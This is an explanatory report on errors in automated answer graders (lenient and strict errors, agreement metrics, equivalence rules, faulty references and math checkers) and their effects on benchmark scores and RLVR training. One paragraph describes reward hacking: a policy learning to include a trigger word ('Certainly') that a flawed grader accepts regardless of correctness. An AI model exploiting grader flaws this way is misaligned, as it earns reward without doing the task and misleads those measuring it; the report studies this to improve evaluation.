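# Lenient and strict errors in automated answer grading, and their effects on benchmarks and training

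## What an answer grader does and the two ways it errs

Automated answer grading uses a computer program to decide whether an answer is correct. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on it because a model can write thousands of answers in the time a person needs to mark a few dozen. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, since the program only has to compare letters. Free-form answers are harder because "0.5", "1/2" and "one half" name the same number, and a question about building regulations may have many acceptable answers, some much longer than others.

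A grader takes a question, a reference answer and a model's response, and marks the response correct or incorrect. The reference answer is the answer, or list of answers, that the test's makers consider correct. The grader decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer, normally without solving the problem itself. It makes a lenient error when it accepts an incorrect answer and a strict error when it rejects a correct one. Statisticians call these a false positive and a false negative, and researchers who train models usually call the grader a verifier.

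### Kinds of grader

The simplest kind of grader is exact match. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines a response as an exact match if and only if it belongs to the set of reference answers. Developers often strip punctuation and very common words first. Without this step, "Napoleon" is marked wrong when the question asks whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, because the reference answer is "Napoleon's".

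For mathematics, developers use symbolic checkers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes the usual steps: the program extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it, and compares it with the reference under some definition of equivalence. One of the four checkers that Xin audited tries up to three comparisons in turn, looking first for identical strings, then for numbers that agree to within one part in 10,000, and then for algebraic equality, which it tests with SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. Other programs stop before the algebraic test. The one in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) standardises the typesetting of answers to a set of competition problems, then compares strings, with an allowance for plain decimals. It accepts three ways of typesetting one half as a fraction as the same answer, but treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Exact match and symbolic checkers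 are both rule-based, meaning that someone wrote down in advance what counts as the same answer.

A learned equivalence model is trained on examples instead of using those rules. Bulian and colleagues collected over 23,000 human ratings of whether one answer could replace another, and trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, to predict the rating from the question, the source passage, the reference answer and the response.

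An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade answers. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the judge for science problems is given the attempted answer and the reference answer, but not the question. It is instructed to reply YES or NO, allowing for equivalent algebra, alternative names of compounds and rounding to one decimal place. Other judges are given the question and the whole response. Some developers train a language model for grading instead of prompting a general one, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares the two approaches.

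Many current systems combine these methods. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, uses pattern matching for multiple-choice questions and an LLM judge for short answers. For questions that require a search, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) runs exact match first and uses a judge only for answers that don't match. The judge can only change rejections to acceptances, so the combination makes no more strict errors than exact match alone and no fewer lenient ones.

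A grader may also return no verdict. Symbolic checkers can crash or run out of time, and some LLM judges give no decision. Xin counts these cases separately. Otherwise, a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have correctly rejected them all.

### Two uses for the verdict

The first use of a grader is to measure a model's performance on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. The model's score is the share of its responses that the grader accepts. A wrong verdict makes the score wrong but does not change the model.

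The second use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model in training, called the policy, writes a group of responses to each question, and the grader gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes the standard calculation. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

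Suppose a policy writes eight responses and two are correct. With a perfect grader, each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the grader rejects one of the two correct responses, that response gets −0.38, and training pushes the policy away from it. A lenient error instead reinforces a wrong answer.

### Counting the errors

Researchers measure how often a grader errs by having people mark a sample of the same responses and cross-tabulating the two sets of labels. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Case Law* for a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law. The questions came from a public petition portal, and the reference answers were the National Fire Agency's official replies. The grader was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to return 1 if an answer was factually correct and comprehensive enough relative to the official reply, and 0 otherwise.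 Two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's answers independently, with the official reply and the relevant statutes in front of them.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The column totals give the true accuracy, A, of 72.0%, and the row totals give the reported accuracy, R, of 62.1%. The judge's verdicts therefore understate the model's accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

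Each error rate has a different denominator. The lenient error rate, L, is the share of incorrect answers that the grader accepts, which is 0.9 / 28.0, or 3.2%. The strict error rate, S, is the share of correct answers that it rejects, which is 10.8 / 72.0, or 15.0%. Chae and colleagues give 10.8% as the false negative rate, but that is a share of all answers, so it would change with the difficulty of the questions even if S stayed the same. L is the less reliable of the two figures because fewer than 1% of all answers were incorrect ones that the judge accepted.

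Youden's index, J, is 1 − L − S, or 0.82 for this judge. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information about correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Balanced error is the average of L and S, or (1 − J)/2, which is 9.1% here. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) extends the definitions of L and S to graders that award marks between 0 and 1. Lenient error becomes the average mark on incorrect answers, and strict error becomes the average shortfall from full marks on correct ones. With yes-or-no verdicts, these reduce to L and S.

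In one strict error from the fire-safety sample, someone had asked whether an open-air vehicle ramp might be exempt from fire detectors. The official reply named one exemption that could apply and advised consulting the local fire station. The model listed all the exemptions in the technical standard, including that one. The judge rejected the model's answer, but the human raters accepted it. Chae and colleagues attribute most such errors to the judge treating short official replies as complete and penalising extra detail.

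Their example of a lenient error is less clear. The official reply told the operators of a military building to ask the Ministry of National Defense for a missing date. The model referred them to the fire authorities, and the judge accepted this answer. The raters marked it incorrect, yet the paper's commentary on the case defends the model's advice as sound. The accuracy of L and S depends on the human labels, and people can disagree about what counts as correct.

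Other graders make mostly lenient errors. *VisualNeedle* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about small details in crowded images. Answers are graded by exact match, and an LLM judge grades those that don't match. Human reviewers checked 1,800 responses and found 61 lenient errors and 3 strict ones, so L is 6.1% and S is 0.4%. These errors raised the reported accuracy from the true 44.1% to 47.3%.

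### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Papers often describe a grader by its agreement with human labels, the share of answers on which the two match. For the fire-safety judge this is 61.2 + 27.1, or 88.3%. Agreement would be the same if the two error rates were swapped, with 10.8% of answers wrong but accepted and 0.9% right but rejected. The judge would then overstate the model's accuracy by about ten points instead of understating it.

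Agreement with human labels also makes a grader look better than it is when most answers are correct. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did on fire-safety law. Its S is 0, but its L is 100% because it accepts all 10 wrong answers.

Cohen's kappa, written κ, is the usual remedy. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which used it to compare LLM judges with human annotators, gives the formula

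κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect by chance. To get p_e, imagine that the grader accepts and rejects as often as it really does, but without regard to which answers the humans marked correct. The accept-everything grader accepts 100% of answers and the humans accept 90%, so both accept 0.90 of the time by chance. Both reject 0 × 0.10 of the time, which is never. That makes p_e 0.90, the same as the observed agreement, and κ is 0. For the fire-safety judge p_e is 0.55 and κ comes to 0.74. (The κ of 0.88 that Chae and colleagues report measures how well the two human raters agreed with each other.)

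Percent agreement can be much higher than κ. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on a related task, in which they chose the better of two responses or called a tie. On one of its three benchmarks, 85% agreement corresponded to a κ of about 0.48.

Kappa exposes a grader that accepts everything, but like agreement, it doesn't show whether a grader's errors are mostly lenient or mostly strict. Swapping the fire-safety judge's counts of lenient and strict errors would leave κ at 0.74. The table below compares the cases. Its measures of error are calculated from the counts or percentages above, except for the agreement figures and the κ for the image questions.

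| Case | True accuracy | Reported accuracy | Agreement | κ | L | S | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-safety law | 72.0% | 62.1% | 88.3% | 0.74 | 3.2% | 15.0% | 0.82 |
| The same, errors swapped | 62.1% | 72.0% | 88.3% | 0.74 | 28.5% | 1.4% | 0.70 |
| Image questions | 44.1% | 47.3% | 96.4% | 0.93 | 6.1% | 0.4% | 0.94 |
| Accepts everything | 90.0% | 100% | 90.0% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

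Another drawback of kappa, according to Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) in *Balanced Accuracy*, is that its value depends on the share of answers that are correct. A grader with L and S both at 10% has a κ of 0.80 when half the answers are correct and 0.59 when nine in ten are, but its J is 0.80 in both cases. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus balanced error. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked a set of models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain agreement. The simulated error rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Most real judges have much lower error rates, so the margin may differ for them.

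J also does not show whether a grader leans toward lenient or strict errors. A grader with L at 20% and S at 0 has the same J as one with L at 0 and S at 20%. Readers need both L and S to see the direction, and they can calculate them if a paper reports the four cells.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

L and S are averages, so two graders with the same L and S can err on quite different answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separate random errors from systematic ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They built their examples by adding errors to a perfect grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

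The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. For example, one damaged version of the grader accepts every wrong answer with the same 20% probability.

A systematic error depends on something else about the question or the answer. Another damaged version rejects correct answers that contain a common typesetting code for displayed formulas. Systematic errors also occur when nobody has planted them. The symbolic checker with three comparisons, described above, tolerates a difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 where the reference is 10,000. Xin gave it answers that were off by one. Among those on which it returned a verdict, it accepted 16% on average, but it accepted none when the reference was below 10,000 and all when the reference was 10,000 or more.

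"Systematic" has a second meaning in work on LLM judges, which may grade the same answer differently on different runs. Feng and colleagues split each error into its average over many runs, which they call the systematic part, and the fluctuation around that average. If a judge rejects a certain correct paraphrase in seven runs out of ten, averaging over more runs will smooth out the fluctuation, but the average mark will settle near 0.3 instead of 1. An error that varies between runs can still be systematic in this report's sense if the judge treats paraphrases worse than other correct answers.

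An exploitable error is a systematic lenient error that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi add the condition that the policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues made a grader that accepts any response containing the word "Certainly". A policy that sometimes uses that word is rewarded each time, whether or not its answer is right, and so learns to use it more. L then rises during training even though the grader hasn't changed. With random errors L cannot rise, because the policy has no trigger to learn. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the model as well as the grader, since this flaw would not affect the training of a policy that never wrote "Certainly".

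## When two answers count as equivalent

Lenient and strict errors can be identified only after someone has decided which responses are correct. Requiring exact wording is too narrow, and requiring the same meaning is too vague when a response adds a detail, omits one, or names two items out of three. Researchers have written definitions and rules for such cases, but the rules sometimes differ.

### A definition that depends on the question

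Bulian and colleagues accept a response in place of the reference answer if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading and little that is superfluous. Relevance depends on the question and on the passage that contains the answer.

Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question or the source passage. When the question is what types of teachers are retiring the most and the reference answer is "secondary school teachers", "secondary school" is acceptable because the question already contains the word "teachers". When the question is who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future, "Queen Bees" can replace "women" only because the source passage uses it as a metaphor. A grader given only the two answers, such as the judge for science problems in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cannot use this context.

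Answer equivalence is asymmetric, unlike equivalence in mathematics. One question asked what besides sunny days is typical of Southern California's weather. The reference answer was "infrequent rain", and a model answered "rain", which fails because it omits the important word "infrequent". If the two were swapped, "infrequent rain" could replace "rain" because it adds relevant information. Token F1, a common score based on the words that two answers share, is 0.67 in both directions.

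Bulian and colleagues asked raters whether a response was completely different from the reference and, if not, whether it would convey at least the same information to the person who asked the question. They left the word "equivalence" out of the instructions so that raters would not each interpret it in their own way. Raters accepted 55% of the pairs that were not exact matches, and two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time.

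*Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024) builds a grader on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It happened on 20 December" entails "It happened in December", but not the other way round.

### Acceptance rules

Even with a definition, raters must decide what is relevant. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) uses more specific rules, adapted from the rulebooks of *Jeopardy!*, the American quiz show; National Academic Quiz Tournaments, which runs school and open contests; and a competition for question-answering programs.

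They arrived at seven rules. Widely recognised aliases are acceptable. Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation. A response may give less detail than the reference if it keeps what the question requires, and more detail if it contradicts nothing. Shared words do not make two answers equivalent, and irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions count as wrong. A correct answer is acceptable even if it is not in the reference list. The table gives some of their examples.

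| Question | Reference answer | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What year did World War II end? | 1945 | Sep 2, 1945 | Correct |
| When did Joe Biden become president? | Jan 20, 2021 | 2021 | Incorrect |
| How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | Incorrect |
| Who discovered penicillin? | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | Correct |
| In what insect family is protective colouring common? | Beetle | Beetle and Formicidae | Incorrect |
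| When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | Correct |

How specific an answer must be also depends on the question. An earlier version of the rules, *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), accepts "1945" where the reference is "Sep 2, 1945" because the question asks only for the year. It rejects "2021" in an example about Biden because that question asks "when", which calls for the date.

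Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, gave their raters a shorter set of guidelines for trivia questions. If the reference is "December 20", then "December" is incorrect because it is not specific enough. "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the extra information is not wrong and does not conflict with the rest of the answer. Polite padding around a correct answer does not make it incorrect. Three raters who followed these guidelines each agreed with the majority verdict about 98.5% of the time.

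Agreement was lower under the seven quiz rules, which Li and colleagues applied to a wider range of questions. Among 6,626 responses that exact match had rejected and two annotators had marked, the annotators disagreed on 12.1%. The published examples show how fine the distinctions can be. "A rock" is not acceptable for "a boulder" because a rock can be any size, but "endoscope" is acceptable for "laparoscope" even though it is also the broader term. The *Jeopardy!* host first ruled "endoscope" wrong, and the show later reversed the decision.

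### Hard cases

A stricter rule on less specific answers can make a grader appear to make more lenient errors. Thakur and colleagues asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and marked a list incorrect if it gave "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I". As the judge, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the responses that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the underspecified ones. If the rule had allowed plain "Edward", some of the underspecified responses that the judge accepted would have counted as correct acceptances instead of lenient errors.

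An answer usually fails if it omits an item from a list or adds a wrong one. The judge prompt in *Cortex* (2026) gives both "Malia" and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as examples of incorrect answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The prompt's stated reason is that such answers contradict the reference or repeat themselves, but "Malia" does neither, so the judge has to infer from the example that an omission makes an answer incorrect. Some questions don't require every item listed in the reference. For example, Li and colleagues accepted a single year for the Warriors' championships.

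Some responses offer several candidate answers without choosing one. If graders accepted these responses, a model could raise its score by naming every plausible answer. The judge prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) therefore treats them as incorrect. Feng and colleagues designed their grader to give such responses a quarter of full marks, yet their human annotators judged about 69% of them correct. These responses made up only about 2% of the sample, so the percentage is imprecise, but the rule was clearly stricter than the human judgments it was meant to match.

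For numerical answers, a grader needs a rule for how much difference to allow. *Auditing the Judge* uses its string comparison only for competition problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it compares values, so 64, 64.0 and 64.00 are the same answer. The science judge in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* accepts 6.69 for 6.7. Rounding is reasonable for a measured quantity but not for a count. An answer of 10,001 is close enough to 10,000 if the answer is a distance in metres, but wrong if it is the number of ways to arrange some objects.

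Mathematical equality can be the wrong test when a question requires an answer in a particular form. If the reference is 1/2 and the question only asks for a value, a checker that compares strings makes a strict error by rejecting 2/4. If the question asks for lowest terms, a checker that tests algebraic equality makes a lenient error by accepting 2/4.

The rules also conflict over correct answers that include a false detail. Suppose a question asks only for a date, and the response is "December 20, in Paris" when the event took place in London. The response is incorrect under Thakur and colleagues' guidelines because the extra information is wrong. It is correct under the prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, which allows extra details that don't change or contradict the answer, because the wrong city does not affect the date. Feng and colleagues likewise instructed their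 grader to penalise false statements about what the question asks and to ignore errors in other details.

### Agreement with the reference and factual correctness

All of these rules, except the last of the seven quiz rules, assume that the reference answer is true and complete. When the reference is wrong or incomplete, "correct" can mean either that a response agrees with the reference or that the response is true.

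In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) judged answers by whether they agreed with the reference. They labelled the answers of five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to questions from two standard benchmarks, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, to create EVOUNA, a dataset commonly used to test graders. They removed questions whose answers change over time and references with severe errors of form, but they kept some references that contained factual errors and judged the responses against them. One question asks where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, a novel about teenage gangs, and the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". ChatGPT's answer, that they live on the East Side of town, is true of the novel but is labelled incorrect in EVOUNA.

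Feng and colleagues relabelled part of EVOUNA by factual correctness. They drew 998 answers, about half of which EVOUNA marks correct, and had people label 400 of them. These were the 167 answers on which their own grader disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges, and 233 drawn at random from the rest. Two annotators saw only the question and the answer, looked up the facts and recorded their sources. A third settled their disagreements. Feng and colleagues then weighted the labels to represent the full sample.

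About 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct were factually wrong. Agreement with a reference was therefore much better evidence that an answer was true than disagreement was that it was false.

Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.74 overall, 0.85 on the random answers and 0.50 on the disputed ones. Wang and colleagues' annotators reached 0.86 or more on every part of EVOUNA, but their task was easier because they did not have to establish the facts and their samples did not favour disputed answers. The 30% figure therefore comes from less consistent judgements than the labels it corrects, although annotator disagreement alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 30% and 4%.

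One of the relabelled questions asks for the largest city in Ohio. The references list only Cleveland, which Columbus has since overtaken. The question had survived the removal of those with changing answers. The choice of standard reverses the assessment of every possible verdict on it:

| Response | Grader's verdict | Judged by the reference | Judged by the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus | Rejects | No error | Strict error |
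| Columbus | Accepts | Lenient error | No error |
| Cleveland | Accepts | No error | Lenient error |
| Cleveland | Rejects | Strict error | No error |

References can also be too narrow. One question was where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. A system answered "Melbourne", but the references list only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of the city. Feng and colleagues' annotators accepted "Melbourne", but it would be underspecified under Thakur and colleagues' guidelines. In an earlier check of 52 questions, Feng and colleagues found 11 reference lists that were partly wrong. Sometimes a reference answered only half of the question, such as where a river ends but not where it starts.

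Many graders mix the two standards. One prompt that Thakur and colleagues tested tells the judge not to count a match that depends on outside knowledge. By contrast, the labelling rules in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) include a "World Knowledge Override", to be used sparingly. Li and colleagues' last rule has the same effect, since it accepts correct answers missing from the list. A judge with such a rule needs factual knowledge as well as the ability to compare answers, and its verdicts may change with the model used.

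### Wrong references, ambiguous questions and wrong verdicts

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons a good answer may receive no credit: an ambiguous question, an incorrect answer key and improper grading. In an example of improper grading from a Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work, the program accepts only "4" and marks "$4.00" wrong. The question and the key are both sound, so the verdict is a strict error by either standard.

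If the answer key is wrong, a grader that compares answers to it perfectly will still fail correct answers and pass those that repeat the key's mistake. These results don't count as grader errors when accuracy is measured by agreement with the key, and a better grader of the same kind would not change them.

Ambiguous questions are harder to classify because more than one answer may be true. Li and colleagues describe a *Jeopardy!* clue about a 19th-century encyclopaedia entry that the anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote on "this capital". The reference answer was Moscow, and a contestant said Saint Petersburg. Saint Petersburg was Russia's capital when Kropotkin wrote the entry, and Moscow became the capital within his lifetime, so the panel eventually accepted both. Someone measuring L and S must decide whether to accept every reasonable reading, accept only the one in the key, or leave the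 question out. Feng and colleagues let annotators mark an answer undeterminable if the question lacked necessary information, such as a date, and counted those answers towards neither rate.

Truong and colleagues look for all three faults in the pattern of scores. If a question measures the same ability as the rest of the benchmark, models that do well overall should do better on it than models that do badly. A question that stronger models fail more often is therefore suspect. On nine benchmarks, experts who checked the 50 most suspicious questions found faults in up to 84% of them. Scores alone can't distinguish the faults, because a wrong key and a faulty grader can both penalise models that answer correctly. Someone has to read the question and the key to identify the fault. Grading faults take the most work to detect because the reviewer must also read the models' responses.

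Grading issues can also be the most common reason a benchmark question is invalid. The Stanford team inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded on HELM, a public leaderboard, and judged about 30 invalid. About 28 of these (93.3%) had grading issues, one was ambiguous, and one had an incorrect key. The result comes from one benchmark and one grading program. GSM8K's answers are single numbers, which are easier to get right in a key than, for example, where a fictional character comes from. On EVOUNA, where people rather than a program compared the answers, incomplete and outdated reference answers were a much larger problem.

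### What a reported error rate refers to

L and S are defined only relative to a stated standard. A grader that reproduces EVOUNA's labels exactly has an L and S of 0 if the standard is agreement with the reference. If the standard is factual correctness, the weighted counts from Feng and colleagues' sample imply an S of 22.5% and an L of 6.5%.

These rates differ from the 30% and 4% above because they have different denominators. S is a share of the factually correct answers, not of those labeled incorrect in EVOUNA. The rates also depend on the sample, which was chosen so that half its answers were labeled correct in EVOUNA and half incorrect. In EVOUNA as a whole, people marked about 78% of answers correct. If the 30% and 4% held there too, the same grader would have an S of about 8% and an L of about 18%, but its strict errors would still outnumber its lenient ones by about two to one.

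Two graders' error rates can therefore be meaningfully compared only if the human labels follow the same standard and the same rules for coarse answers, partial lists and false asides. Even then, the rates depend partly on who applies the rules. In Feng and colleagues' study, one annotator marked 113 answers incorrect and the other marked 88. Their grader's balanced error was 7.7% when a third annotator settled the disagreements, 8.5% when the more lenient annotator's labels were used for all of them, and 10.1% when the stricter annotator's labels were used.

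## Why rule-based checkers reject correct answers

A rule-based checker accepts only the forms of an answer that its programmers anticipated, so it errs mostly by rejecting correct answers written another way. Researchers first measured the problem on short factual questions graded by exact match.

### Exact match on factual questions

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions. The exact-match program ignored capital letters, punctuation and articles. Two people also judged the answers with the help of a search engine, and a third settled their disagreements. When its prompt contained only the question, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement.

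Kamalloo and colleagues calculated the human score by adding every answer that the raters accepted to the reference list. Exact match makes no lenient errors by this count, so the whole gap between the two scores comes from strict errors. S was 82% for InstructGPT and between 22% and 31% for the ten older question-answering systems. When the prompt also contained 64 example questions with their answers, InstructGPT's S fell to 55%. Its exact-match score rose by 21 points but its true accuracy rose by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from changes in the wording of its answers.

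The raters accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half gave the reference answer in other words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar", or put it in a sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Another fifth answered questions whose reference lists left out some acceptable answers, and 15% gave a date or place at a different level of detail than the reference did. Another 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references.

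Giving partial credit for shared words doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) gives an example in which "the NFL" scores zero against "National Football League" on both exact match and token F1, because they share no words. Writing the reference answers as patterns that allow several wordings helps more. Kamalloo and colleagues found that pattern matching understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average on an older set of questions with references of that kind, compared with 24 points for exact match on Natural Questions. The systems tested on the two sets were not all the same.

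The loss also varies between benchmarks. For the five systems that Wang and colleagues tested, human scores exceeded word-matching scores by an average of 13 points on Natural Questions but only 2 on TriviaQA. These are net differences, so some strict and lenient errors may have cancelled each other out. Despite such results, 12 of the 14 papers that Li and colleagues listed from 2022 to 2024 as training question-answering models still used exact match or token F1.

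### Extraction, normalisation and comparison

Checkers for mathematics extract the final answer first, so a correct number inside a sentence can pass. They can still reject a correct answer if extraction, normalisation or comparison goes wrong. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples from a public ranking of openly available models, where the company replaced the old grader with Math-Verify.

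The old grader extracted an answer only if the model introduced it with the words "Final answer is" and closed with "I hope it is correct". One model ended its solution by stating that a triangle's perimeter was 14 + 7√2 inches, and the grader extracted no answer. It also missed answers that models had put in a box, a common convention in LaTeX, the typesetting language they use for formulas. Similarly, Epoch AI's *math level 5* gives a response no points unless the answer follows the word "ANSWER:". The prompt asks for that format, so rejecting a correct answer without it is a strict error only if the benchmark is meant to measure mathematics alone.

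According to its documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, Math-Verify searches for an answer using a list of patterns, ordered from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first. The general patterns find answers that the specific ones miss, but they can also pick up a number that is not the model's final answer.

Normalisation converts the extracted text into a standard form, usually an expression that SymPy can handle. The leaderboard's old grader read the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, as the number 0. It could not read "100%", an interval or a matrix. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing can also alter the reference answer, in which case the checker compares a correct response with the wrong target. Developers are still finding such faults. In May 2026, the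 maintainers of the UK AI Security Institute's *MATH* grading program corrected how it handles single dollar signs, which mark formulas in LaTeX.

An answer that passes both steps can still fail the comparison. The old leaderboard grader treated "k = 1" as different from "1", and the union of {1} and {1, 4} as different from {1, 4}. It also rejected 0.333333 for 1/3, but that rejection is an error only if the grading rule allows rounding. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder case, in which a checker rejected 45° where the reference was π/4. The two are equal because the question asks for an angle, but a checker that compares only the two answers lacks that information.

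Hugging Face reports that Math-Verify handles all of its examples correctly. Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with more than one answer, according to the Skywork report.

### Certifying errors without human labels

Examples show how checkers reject correct answers, but not how often. Measuring S normally requires people to label responses. Xin avoided this by rewriting reference answers according to rules that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop after 1/2 or changing 1/3 to 12/36. A checker should accept all of these rewrites, so every rejection is a strict error. Rewrites that change the value, for instance by adding one, reveal lenient errors when the checker accepts them. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It can mislabel rejections when a question also requires a particular form, since 12/36 would be wrong if the question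 asked for lowest terms.

Xin used 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from GSM8K, MATH (a set of competition problems) and a larger collection called Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000, partly because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real answers. Xin then applied 43 kinds of rewrite to these answers and ran four checkers on the results, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX and one that looks for plain expressions. The other two were DeepSeek-Math's program that tidies and compares strings, and the SymPy checker with three comparisons.

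Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle, and the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. This range overstates the differences in one respect, because the number of rewrites scored varied from 22,953 to 31,266. The right-hand column below uses Xin's results for the excluded forms to compare all four checkers on the same 31,266 rewrites.

| Checker | Accepted, of forms it is meant to handle | Accepted, of all equivalent rewrites |
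|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string comparison | 95.2% | 87% |
| SymPy with three comparisons | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

The string program loses its lead on the full set because it rejects every answer written as a set or an unreduced fraction, and Xin had excluded these answers from the program's score. Without the artificial answers, Xin reports results from 57.5% to 88.3%, with the SymPy checker slightly ahead of the string program.

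The two configurations of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Almost half of those disagreements involved forms that the plain-expression configuration is not meant to handle. On the remaining forms, the two still disagreed on about 36% of rewrites, as calculated from Xin's tables. Reporting a benchmark score with only the library's name therefore omits a setting that can change many verdicts. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the library's default, but the documentation on Ecosyste.ms says the default uses both modes together, so the results for either configuration may not apply to someone who keeps the default settings.

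Many of the rejected rewrites differed only trivially from the reference. Both configurations of Math-Verify accepted one half written in LaTeX but rejected it when a full stop or line break followed. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. Xin concludes that most of the errors come from untidy strings, which are easy to fix, rather than from the difficulty of parsing formulas.

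These percentages depend heavily on the mix of tests. Half of the 31,266 tests (15,704) rewrote whitespace or punctuation, while only 634 involved sets. The LaTeX configuration rejected similar shares of the two groups, 37.2% and 37.5% respectively. Removing trailing punctuation would be an easy improvement, but the 93.0% figure does not mean that it would remove 93% of the errors on a real benchmark.

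Xin reports some extraction failures separately because not all the checkers are designed to extract answers. The string program accepted none of the boxed answers, since it is meant to run after another program has removed the box. Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of them in its LaTeX configuration and 8.0% in the other. If a developer combines an extraction program with a checker designed for a different format, the checker can therefore reject nearly every correct answer even though both programs work as intended.

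### Crashes and rejections

The SymPy checker accepted 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites and failed to parse the other 12.7%. The failures included all 2,062 unreduced fractions, which an algebraic comparison should handle well. S is 12.7% if parsing failures count as rejections and zero if they are left out.

The first figure measures the loss when a grading script treats a missing verdict as "incorrect", as some do, because correct answers that crash the checker then get no credit. The second shows that the fault is in the parser, so adding equivalence rules to this checker would achieve nothing until the parser could read the answers. The DeepSeek-Math checker lost about the same share of the full set, 13%, but it returned a verdict every time, so its developers would have to change which answers it accepts.

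### A tolerance that accepts wrong answers

The SymPy checker accepts answers that are off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more, because its tolerance grows with the reference. It treats a response x as equal to a reference r when

|x − r| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |r|

If the reference is 5,000, the allowance is 0.5, so the checker rejects 5,001. At 10,000 the allowance is 1, and at one million it is 100, so the checker accepts 1,000,100.

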